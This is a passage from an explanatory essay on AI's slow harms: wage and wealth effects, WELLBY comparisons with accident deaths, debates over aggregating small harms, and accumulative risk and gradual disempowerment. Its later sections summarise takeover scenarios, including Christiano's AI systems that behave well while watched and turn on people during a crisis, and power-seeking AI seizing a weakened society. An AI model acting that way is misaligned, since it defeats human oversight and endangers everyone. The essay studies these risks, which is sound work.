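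AI also doesn't always help the weakest. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones. Owners who had been doing well increased their profits and revenues by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, so the adviser widened the gap between the two groups.

Lower prices are a better reason for optimism. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that US innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to customers. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell by a factor of more than 280 in about two years. Someone who gets free legal or medical advice from a chatbot is better off in a way that income statistics don't measure.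 AI has not yet clearly lowered the prices of other goods, and the building boom may raise prices in the short run. Barr named AI as a source of inflation in November.

### If machines can do all the work

Economists agree that automation can make society as a whole richer while making some workers poorer. They disagree about how likely this is and what would prevent it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz start from the premise that the winners gain more than the losers lose, so everyone could benefit if governments could redistribute money at no cost. In practice, taxes are costly and the winners may resist them, so workers can lose. Innovators may earn far more than they needed to justify their work, and machines may lower wages while raising the value of scarce resources such as land. Taxing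 those windfalls would do relatively little economic damage, because the owners did nothing extra to earn them.

Daron Acemoglu puts more weight on which technologies companies choose to develop. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he argues that they automate too much and do too little to make workers more productive. Suppose a machine costs $19 an hour and replaces a worker who costs $20. The employer saves $1, but the worker loses a $20 wage. A machine that cost $2 would save so much that prices would fall, customers would spend more on other things and new jobs would appear. Automation that saves little can therefore be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) attribute 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to the automation of tasks that particular groups of workers used to do. This is good evidence for the mechanism,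 though it concerns industrial robots and office software rather than chatbots.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider what happens if machines can eventually do everything. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating over generations, because rich people save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. When rich people accumulated more hammers, each hammer became less valuable and each worker more valuable. Full automation would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth, because capital would no longer need workers.

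Wages would then have a ceiling. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, does everything a worker can do in a year and loses 20% of its value annually, and investors want a 5% return. Using it costs

$$100{,}000\times(0.20+0.05)=25{,}000$$

dollars a year, so no employer would pay a worker more than that for the same work. Owners could keep adding machines and total income could keep growing, but total wages could not, so the labour share would shrink towards zero. After that, small differences in returns would matter enormously. A family whose wealth grew by 5% a year would have about seven times as much after a century as a family that started with the same amount and earned 3%.

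Trammell and Patel see no obvious solution, but they argue for a progressive tax on capital in every country, since owners could move their machines out of any single country that taxed them. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the case for this tax from the claim that the labour share will go to zero. He points out that the overall argument mixes several questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. In the example above, $20,000 of the $25,000 only replaces the machine's lost value. Owners can't add that part to their fortunes, so even if the labour share were close to zero, we could tell little from it about how fast they were getting richer.

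The technology writer Ben Thompson has a more basic objection, summarised in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He finds it hard to believe in a world where AI does everything but today's property laws still protect the descendants of today's shareholders. He also expects people to find new work that others value, as they did when farming stopped needing most of the population. But farm workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, and the prediction concerns a world where no such jobs are left. The objection about property is stronger, because the shareholders' wealth would have to survive centuries of upheaval. The larger danger in such a world might be that most people permanently lose their influence over how it is run.

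None of this is a forecast for the next few years. Full automation would need robots as well as chatbots. Bales takes the possibility seriously and thinks it would be the most dramatic way for AI to depress wages. A falling labour share would be an early warning, but we can't tell from the 2026 figure whether the process has begun.

### When is inequality a harm?

Some philosophers think inequality is bad in itself. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on this view, making rich people poorer would be an improvement in one respect even if nobody gained. A weaker view avoids this problem because it objects to inequality only for its effects. An extra $1,000 does more for someone on $20,000 a year than for someone on $2 million, so a society gets less well-being from the same income if most of it goes to the rich. On the weaker view, AI does harm when a clerk loses wages, but not simply because a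 billionaire's AI shares gain value. The rise in share prices would then be a much smaller harm than its effect on wealth statistics suggests, unless great wealth damages other things that people care about.

Political power is the most plausible of these. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed US policies with opinion surveys and found that, after accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on government policy. Other political scientists replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on about 90% of these policies, and that when they disagree, the rich get the outcome they want only slightly more than half the time. The evidence that money buys influence is moderate, and the size of the effect is in dispute. Investors and executives from the AI industry launched a campaign group called Leading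 the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure nevertheless helped decide the 2026 midterms.

The link with trust is weaker. Andreas Bergh and Christian Bjørnskov (2014) found that more equal countries tend to be more trusting mainly because trusting people support welfare states that reduce inequality. In their data, reducing inequality did not increase trust.

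Losing a job looks much more dangerous to health than inequality does. Poor people die younger than rich people almost everywhere, but poor health also makes people poor. To separate the two effects, David Cesarini and colleagues (2016) studied Swedish lottery players and found that winning a large sum had no clear effect on how long adults lived. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The workers' death rate rose by 50% to 100% in the following year and was still 10% to 15% higher two decades later. For a man laid off at 40, that implies a loss of 1 to 1.5 years of life.

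If AI's main effect so far is that companies don't hire young people, the closer comparison is with graduates who enter the job market in a recession. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) studied Americans who started work during the recession of the early 1980s. These workers earned less for years, and from their late thirties they died at higher rates than people who had started in better times, from causes including heart disease, liver disease and drug overdoses. A weak market for first jobs in the 2020s might not do the same damage, particularly if it recovers quickly or affects only a few occupations. If it does the same damage, the deaths will come in the 2040s, and no incident database will connect them to AI.

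## Can small harms to many people outweigh deaths in accidents?

Small harms to many people can outweigh deaths in accidents if the harms are simply added up. If AI made 500 million people very slightly less satisfied with their lives, the total loss could equal the loss from tens of thousands of deaths a year. But nobody knows whether AI has an effect of that size, or even whether the effect is good or bad. Philosophers also disagree about whether it makes sense to add up small harms in this way.

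### A common unit

The total size of a slow harm is the number of people affected ($N$), multiplied by the average loss to each of them ($d$) and by how long the loss lasts ($t$):

$$H = N \times d \times t.$$

To compare this with deaths, we need a unit that measures both. UK government economists use the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A policy that raises 1,000 people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years produces 400 WELLBYs.

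HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of two estimates. The lower estimate starts from the government's existing value of roughly £70,000 for a year of life in good health. The guidance assumes that healthy people rate their lives at about 8 and that a life rated 1 is no better than death, so a healthy year is worth seven WELLBYs and each WELLBY is worth about £10,000. The higher estimate, about £16,000, comes from research on how much life satisfaction rises with income.

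These figures affect government decisions. The Scottish Government, for example, has used WELLBYs to value moving people from unemployment into work. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked in June 2026 about updating the guidance, the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 version.

### An invented example

Suppose that AI lowers the life satisfaction of 500 million users by an average of 0.01 points for a year. The loss is

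$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ WELLBYs}.$$

Suppose that someone who dies in an accident would otherwise have lived for another 40 years with a life satisfaction of 7. The size of the loss also depends on the neutral level, the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse than being dead. If that level is 2, each year of life is worth five points and the death is a loss of 40 × 5 = 200 WELLBYs. The slow harm is then as large as 25,000 such deaths. If AI instead raised life satisfaction by 0.01 points, the benefit would equal preventing 25,000 such deaths.

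The table shows how many deaths would equal a year's loss under other assumptions.

| Neutral level | Loss of 0.001 points | Loss of 0.01 points | Loss of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,790 | 17,900 | 179,000 |
| 1 | 2,080 | 20,800 | 208,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 6,250 | 62,500 | 625,000 |

A higher neutral level makes each death count for less, so the slow harm looks worse by comparison. HM Treasury uses a neutral level of 1. A small survey put it at about 2, but many more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide, so the Treasury thought 2 might be too high. Choosing between 1 and 2 changes the answer by only about a fifth. The effect of AI on each user matters much more, because it could easily be ten times larger or smaller than 0.01, or have the opposite sign. The answer also depends on how long the effect lasts. If users got used to the change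 and recovered after six months, the loss would equal 12,500 deaths.

An average loss of 0.01 points could hide serious harm to some users. *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (World Wellbeing Movement, 2026) puts the average drop in life satisfaction after losing a spouse or becoming unemployed at 0.7 points. If one user in 70 became that much less satisfied and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.01 points. Average life satisfaction in the UK fell by 20 times as much, 0.2 points, between 2019 and 2025.

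We can also calculate how much life satisfaction 500 million users would have to lose in a year to match a given number of deaths. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for comparing policies, recommends working out such switching values, meaning how far an assumption would have to change to reverse a conclusion.

| Deaths | WELLBYs lost | Matching loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the number in frontal Autopilot crashes over more than five years | 2,800 | 0.0000056 points |
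| 40,000, roughly the yearly number on US roads | 8 million | 0.016 points |
| 100,000, the expected yearly toll of the hypothetical 1-in-1,000 catastrophe mentioned earlier | 20 million | 0.04 points |

If it is legitimate to add up small losses, almost any average loss would outweigh the deaths in the first row. Almost any average gain would outweigh them too, so this conclusion is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with a catastrophe depends much more on the size of the effect, and both the 1 in 1,000 chance and the 0.01 points are invented figures.

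### Too small to measure

The obvious way to find out whether AI lowers life satisfaction by 0.01 points would be a randomised trial, but it would have to be enormous. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's ratings (a measure of how much they vary) and $\delta$ is the effect to detect. The two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a standard deviation of 2 points,

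$$n = \frac{2 \times 2^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 628{,}000,$$

so the trial would need about 1.26 million people. (Rounding the $z$ values to two decimal places, as here, gives a slightly smaller number.)

Trials of the usual size provide very little information about effects this small. If a trial with 1,000 people in each group finds no difference in life satisfaction, the margin of error is still about 0.18 points in either direction. Across 500 million users, that result is compatible with anything from a harm as large as about 440,000 deaths a year to an equally large benefit.

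Asking people about their lives before the trial as well as after it would let researchers adjust for how satisfied each person was to begin with. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the number of people needed per group would fall by 36%, to about 402,000. A large AI company could run a trial that large, since even 1.26 million people would be only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. For instance, the company could randomly give some users a less flattering version and later ask everyone a single question.

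But a trial of a million people can still give the wrong answer if slightly different people drop out of each group, and adding more participants wouldn't fix this. Suppose that 1% of one group stop replying, and that they are a point less satisfied than everyone else in it. That group's average rises by 0.01, which is as large as the effect the trial was meant to detect.

Changes in how people use the scale could do the same. Fabian (2024) reports long interviews with 100 UK residents about how they choose their ratings. Many never used the top of the scale, and major shocks seemed to change what its points meant to them. WELLBY calculations assume that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that one person's point is worth the same as another's. Fabian reports widespread and severe violations of both assumptions. The Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, describes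 the evidence on these assumptions and on the neutral level as "critically scarce".

HM Treasury has less confidence in estimates for marginal changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema, than in estimates for changes such as losing a job. Using AI every day may be closer to losing a job in this respect, but an effect of 0.01 points is well below what the Treasury's methods can support. The figure of 25,000 deaths shows what would follow from a small effect, but it would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate.

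### From headaches to a death

Even with perfect data, someone might object that no number of tiny losses adds up to something as bad as a death. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that enough mild headaches would together be as bad. He is a consequentialist, so he judges acts by how good or bad their results are.

His argument moves in small steps. One death is less bad than some large number of people being severely mutilated. Those mutilations are less bad than a slightly lesser injury to some much larger number of people. The steps continue through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step is right and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

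Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject either one of the steps or the assumption that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Rejecting the first step means believing that it is worse for one person to die than for everyone else in the universe to be severely mutilated. Rejecting a later step means believing that some injury short of death is worse than any number of slightly milder ones, which Norcross finds even harder to believe.

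Norcross also thinks most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the US would almost certainly save many lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. The victims of fast traffic include children, pedestrians and people who breathe the exhaust, so drivers' acceptance of the risk doesn't fully justify the trade. One objection is that a high speed limit only lets people die, whereas his original example involves killing someone to stop the headaches. Norcross answers that this distinction would settle the matter only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die.

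The distinction matters less for AI safety, where the choice is usually about which harms to prevent, rather than whether to kill someone to spare others a smaller harm. For example, a company with a limited budget might have to choose between making its cars slightly safer and making its chatbot slightly better for people.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument about risk. Norcross argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because five of them would be expected to die. Running that risk is better than five million people each having a headache for a day, since many people would accept a risk that small to avoid a day-long headache. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches. A critic can reply that people who run a risk to avoid their own headache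 get something in return, while the person who dies to spare other people's headaches gets nothing. Much of the disagreement is about whether that difference matters.

### The worker in the transmitter room

The best-known example on the other side comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In the retelling by Politika, an online encyclopaedia of the social sciences, a man called Jones has an accident in a room transmitting a World Cup match to a huge audience. In Scanlon's version, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Most people think we should rescue him at once, however many viewers would miss part of the match. Jones isn't going to die, so if his pain outweighs the disappointment of any number of viewers, a death should too.

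Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains this judgment by requiring that we be able to justify our actions to each person separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong on this view if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people can object only on their own behalf. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't pool their complaints, so their number doesn't matter.

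However, the number of people affected sometimes clearly does matter. Derek Parfit imagined a choice about people who would otherwise all die at 30. We can let one person, Blue, live to 70, or let Blue and a million others live to 35. Blue has by far the strongest individual complaint, so comparing complaints one by one favours giving Blue 40 extra years and everyone else none. Parfit thought that was clearly wrong. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, makes the general point that this kind of theory works well for weighing a life against headaches but makes it hard to explain why we should save more lives rather than fewer.

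Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls his earlier reasoning about numbers "mistaken in several respects". He now thinks that a person who objects to a principle must take account of everyone else's reasons, and that these can add up. Someone stranded alone on a rock therefore can't reasonably object if a rescuer saves several people on another rock instead. If reasons can add up, anyone who wants to protect Jones needs another explanation of why millions of small disappointments don't add up to outweigh the harm to him.

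### Looking for a middle way

One explanation is that a harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the harm on the other side. Philosophers call this partial aggregation, or the relevance view. On this view, many people losing a leg could outweigh one death, because losing a leg is serious even compared with dying. Headaches and interrupted football matches are too minor to count against a death, though they can still be added up and weighed against one another.

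This view fits many people's intuitions, but it becomes unstable when there are more than two groups. Suppose we can prevent one death, 1,000 lost legs or a billion broken fingers. The lost legs outweigh the death, and the broken fingers outweigh the lost legs. But if broken fingers are too minor to count against a death, the death outweighs the broken fingers. Whichever harm we choose to prevent, another outweighs it. van Gils (2019) concludes that any version of the relevance view works only with two groups, and urges followers of Scanlon to choose a theory that can handle more, even if they must give up their judgment about the World Cup. This is a serious practical problem for decisions about AI, which nearly always affect more than two groups.

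Larry Temkin, building on an argument by Stuart Rachels, thinks that "better than" doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next, so every step from death to headaches could be right and the conclusion still wrong. Norcross objects that this can leave someone with no acceptable choice. He imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley towards one person who will die, a million people who will break their legs or ten billion who will get headaches. If each option is worse than one of the others, whatever the driver does is wrong.

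Temkin's case depends partly on the claim that any length of life with a sore hangnail is better than an equally long life that includes two years of torture. Norcross tests this by comparing two 11,000-year lives, each made of two parts. He argues that it could be reasonable to be indifferent between the first parts, which are 100 years with a hangnail and 1,000 years of which two are torture and the rest bliss. It could also be reasonable to be indifferent between the second parts, which are a further 10,900 years with the hangnail and a further 10,000 years of bliss. If neither part of one life is better than the matching part of the other, he says, neither whole life is better, which contradicts Temkin's claim. Temkin could answer that the value of a life isn't just the sum of its parts, but that is close to the point they already disagree about.

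Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, describes this debate as a "curious stalemate" after 50 years, in which both sides say that only their own theory treats people as equals. He argues that both are wrong, because the idea that each person counts equally doesn't tell us whether larger numbers should count for more.

### Harms that nobody can feel

Nobody would notice a loss of 0.01 points, so one may also doubt that it matters. Parfit's example of the harmless torturers is a reason to take such losses seriously. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times, causing severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to say that the torturers had stopped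 doing wrong.

Norcross gives a reason to think that individual changes nobody can feel can be harms, and not only their total. He discusses a similar example by Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The man can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and gets $10,000 each time he moves up, but at 1,000 he is screaming in agony. He wasn't screaming at 0, so at least some of the steps must have made a real difference, even if he couldn't tell which.

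Small harms can matter a great deal when they fall on the same person. If 10,000 polluters each shorten someone's life by one minute, that person loses about a week. Scanlon accepts adding up harms in this way because the victim has one large complaint about the combined effect. On his view, a slow harm that builds up over thousands of conversations with the same user can also be serious, even if we don't add different people's losses together.

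This makes it important to know how much each person loses, which we can't learn from an average. Life-satisfaction surveys usually ask for a whole number, so nobody can report a loss of 0.01 points. The average falls by 0.01 when one person in 100 gives an answer one point lower. Among 500 million users, that could mean that everyone has become imperceptibly less satisfied, which was enough to lower a few people's answers by a point. It could also mean that five million people have each suffered a loss larger than that of becoming unemployed. Norcross would treat the two cases as equally bad if the total losses were the same. Someone who accepts partial aggregation might ignore the first case when comparing it with deaths but would find the second much harder to dismiss.

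Researchers should look for a minority of people who suffer large losses before anyone tries to settle whether many small harms can outweigh a death. If they find one, the case for taking slow harms seriously no longer depends on the answer. Cases of severe delusion and dependence among chatbot users suggest that such a minority exists, though its size and the net effect on everyone else are unknown.

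### What the total leaves out

The UK government warns in *The Green Book* that a single number isn't enough to judge whether a policy is worthwhile. It also says such numbers should be used to compare ways of meeting the same objective, not proposals with different objectives. Its method therefore isn't meant for comparing safer cars with less manipulative chatbots.

**Distribution.** A WELLBY counts a fall from 9 to 8 the same as a fall from 3 to 2, though many people think that harm to someone already badly off is worse. For money, the manual does allow an adjustment. It multiplies a group's gains and losses by

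$$\left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3},$$

so £1 lost by people on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as £1 lost by people on the median. By this measure, lower wages for poorly paid clerks would be a larger harm than the same loss spread across the whole population.

**Consent.** Accidents and slow harms both affect some people who chose the risk and some who didn't. A robotaxi passenger accepts a small risk in return for a ride, but a child crossing the street does not. Someone who uses a flattering chatbot can stop, while a person turned down for a first job because of AI never agreed to the risk. A total that counts all these people together leaves out a difference that matters to most of us.

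**Rights.** If a chatbot deceives a voter who never finds out, the loss in WELLBYs may be zero, since people can rate only what they notice. Contractualists can still say the deception wronged the voter, because people can object to how others treat them as well as to how they end up feeling. A total in WELLBYs would understate the harm of manipulation even if every survey were perfect.

In the total, a death counts the same as an equal loss from a chatbot, even though the death is permanent and the chatbot's maker could correct the chatbot next year. For decisions that are hard to undo, *The Green Book* suggests valuing the flexibility to change course when new information arrives. This is a reason to prevent deaths first when the totals are close, and to act early against slow harms that would also be hard to undo, such as the loss of a skill that nobody is left to teach.

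## Could slow harms add up to a catastrophe?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that losing trust does the same damage whether or not millions of people have also lost their jobs. If harms make each other worse, the sum underestimates the total damage, and some researchers think it could be low enough to miss an existential catastrophe. They have described how slow harms could combine to cause one, but nobody has shown that AI's slow harms amplify each other that strongly. The weakest part of the argument is its explanation of why societies would fail to recover.

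### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. Her comparison is with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. (Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" more narrowly, for harm that develops through someone's repeated conversations with AI.)

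Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Bales uses, has written that such a catastrophe must be a "single decisive event", not a series of events that are bad in total. On that view, a slow build-up might not count. This disagreement is mostly about words, because a slow decline still has a point after which recovery is impossible, even if nobody notices it at the time, and Kasirzadeh's definition includes a triggering event. Her main claim is about what causes the catastrophe. If a blackout destroys a society weakened by years of damage, preventing that blackout may only postpone the collapse.

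### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, when people rely on AI assistants for many decisions and even their mirrors and refrigerators are online. Fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation makes people easier to manipulate again. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.

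Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance. People who think they may be watched stop saying what they believe, so they lose free speech along with privacy. Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already destabilised by manipulation, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

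The scenario explains well why the earlier harms would matter once the power went out. It explains less about the years before, when several of the harms develop side by side without much effect on each other. It also gives little reason to think that the collapse would be permanent, and a temporary collapse would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider this kind of path less plausible than a sudden takeover, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either.

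### How an ordinary shock could become fatal

Whether damage accumulates depends on how well a society repairs it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $D$ measures damage to society on a scale from 0 to 100 and that AI adds $a$ points of new damage a year. When there is little damage, society repairs it at a rate of 40% a year. That rate falls steadily as damage grows, reaching zero at 100, because the damage affects the courts, hospitals and public trust that repairs depend on. Damage then changes at a rate of

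$$\frac{dD}{dt}=a-0.4\,D\left(1-\frac{D}{100}\right).$$

The table shows what happens if a sudden shock, such as a blackout, adds 40 points.

| New damage per year | Level where damage settles | Point of no return | After the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 18 | 82 | Damage jumps to 58, then falls back to 18 |
| 9 points | 34 | 66 | Damage jumps to 74, then keeps growing |
| 11 points | None | None | Damage was already growing without a shock |

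Society survives the blackout in the first row but not the same blackout in the second, although damage was stable beforehand in both. If society kept repairing 40% of the damage each year, however much there was, it would recover in all three rows. Accumulative risk therefore requires the harms to greatly weaken society's ability to repair itself, and not just to be large or numerous.

### Bales's three claims

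Bales tries to show how AI could weaken that ability. He argues that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, which will interact to do much more damage than they would separately. He also argues that the total harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

He starts by assuming that AI becomes far more capable and widespread, but he leaves out the usual features of AI takeover scenarios. Power stays divided among many people and institutions. Change is slow enough for people to keep up with, at least with help from AI tools. No AI agent pursues its goal so single-mindedly that it tries to conquer the world. These assumptions apply only at the start, and later events could overturn them.

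The argument depends mostly on the claim that slow harms interact, and Bales gives four reasons to take that claim seriously. Inequality can shut many ambitious people out of the elite, and they may then lead a popular revolt and weaken the government. A series of emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can shield themselves from many harms, for instance by paying for a private hospital when an accident shuts a public one, so the people with the most power have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

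The evidence for links of this kind is mixed. Countries with less trust had more Covid infections, though differences in the quality of government may explain part of this. Reducing inequality does not seem to make people more trusting. The strength of the links also matters. Suppose five harms would each do 10 units of damage alone, for a total of 50. If each makes every other harm 5% worse, the total rises to 60, but at 50% it rises to 150. Nobody has measured which of these percentages is closer to the truth for AI.

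Bales sees three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. First, a small group could use AI-run armies and surveillance to gain control and keep it indefinitely. Second, competing companies and governments could hand over more and more decisions to AI, because any that refused would fall behind, until AI systems were running society in pursuit of crude targets such as GDP. Third, a power-seeking AI system could more easily take control of a society that was divided or had already given away most of its power.

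He does not claim that any of this is likely. He compares his approach to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, where the aim is to find failures plausible enough to investigate. For the same reason, he mostly sets aside AI's benefits and the ways harms could offset each other. He does mention a few, such as the possibility that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that also prevents other harms, or that AI might make governments more capable.

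An argument can be plausible at every step and still describe something improbable. Someone might put the chance of several serious harms at 90%, the chance that they then interact strongly at 50%, and the chance that the result is an existential catastrophe at 2%. The overall probability would be

$$0.9\times0.5\times0.02=0.009,$$

or just under 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a reader can accept Bales's conclusion and still think the catastrophe very unlikely. Given what is at stake, a 1% chance would still be alarming.

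### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose control of society while it continues to function. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to avoid strikes and revolts. A government that depends on income tax has a practical reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

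If AI did nearly all the work, most tax revenue could come from the companies that owned it, and machines could replace soldiers and officials. The government would then lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Elections and laws could still protect people, but governments would be under less economic pressure to respect them. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling, because each organisation would replace people to keep up with its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

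*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic path to catastrophe in steps: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their paid work, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. A government could prevent the last step by taxing AI's owners and paying everyone an income. The disempowerment argument is that governments would have less reason to do this just when people most needed it.

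One of the few real-world comparisons in *Gradual Disempowerment* is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Researchers disagree about how much this affects democracy. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over long periods, found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may be able to survive without the pressure that taxation creates. But oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and workers, so they are a milder case than full automation would be. One reader complained in a comment that *Gradual Disempowerment* needed more concrete scenarios and evidence of this sort.

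The result could be very different from the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over the direction of civilisation. The economy could grow, the electricity could stay on, and life-satisfaction surveys might show no problem, while people kept voting in elections that decided very little.

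Whether this loss of influence would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Someone who cares only about how good people's lives are might not object to a comfortable life without influence. The strongest reason to object is that people could not put things right if their treatment later got worse. The loss would also have to be permanent to count as a catastrophe, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they can never get it back. People can have very little influence for decades and still recover it, as the citizens of many former dictatorships did.

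### Christiano's two endings

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, described versions of both dangers several years earlier. In the version he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, but not at achieving what they care about. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. The figures keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening.

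In "going out with a bang", training produces AI systems that try to gain influence, because systems that do so tend to spread. They behave well as long as misbehaving would get them shut down. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack leaves society vulnerable, and many systems fail or turn against people at once. Kasirzadeh's scenario has much the same structure, with dependence building up slowly before a shock.

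Christiano said in the discussion below his post that he was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, meaning that they can't build AI that tries to do what its operators want. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow catastrophe could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse problems such as online manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse them would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that in his story the slow catastrophe would lead to a sudden one, with a robot takeover following fairly soon, perhaps after about a year.

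### Does misaligned AI do the real work?

If slow harms become catastrophic only when AI is misaligned, alignment work would address the worst danger, and slow harms would matter mainly for the damage they do to people's lives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, comes close to this position. It guesses that a catastrophe from slow harms without misaligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a great improvement, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

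The opposing view is that solving alignment would not be enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, which remains after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that people might lose out even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. Suppose several small states in an arms race each have a faithful AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and said the argument depends on whether such collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

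Part of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". An AI system that does exactly what a company's owners want is aligned with them, but not with the workers it replaces. Gradual disempowerment could happen even with obedient AI, but only if something stops people from using it to protect themselves. The two main possibilities are that people can't cooperate, as in the arms race, or that a small group controls the best systems and doesn't want to help. The second is much the same as the concentration of power that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers far more likely, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

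The unreliability of today's AI makes a takeover less likely, but it could also make slow harms more likely. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that every takeover scenario requires AI to work reliably for a long time without people stopping it. On one set of real tax problems, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but right on all five of five attempts only 29% of the time ($0.78^5\approx0.29$). A slow handover doesn't require AI to work reliably for long stretches without being stopped. Companies that want dependable results will reorganise work around what AI does well, and may find this hard to undo. Skorburg accepts that the gap in reliability will close, so it protects against a takeover only temporarily.

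### Would societies recover or adapt?

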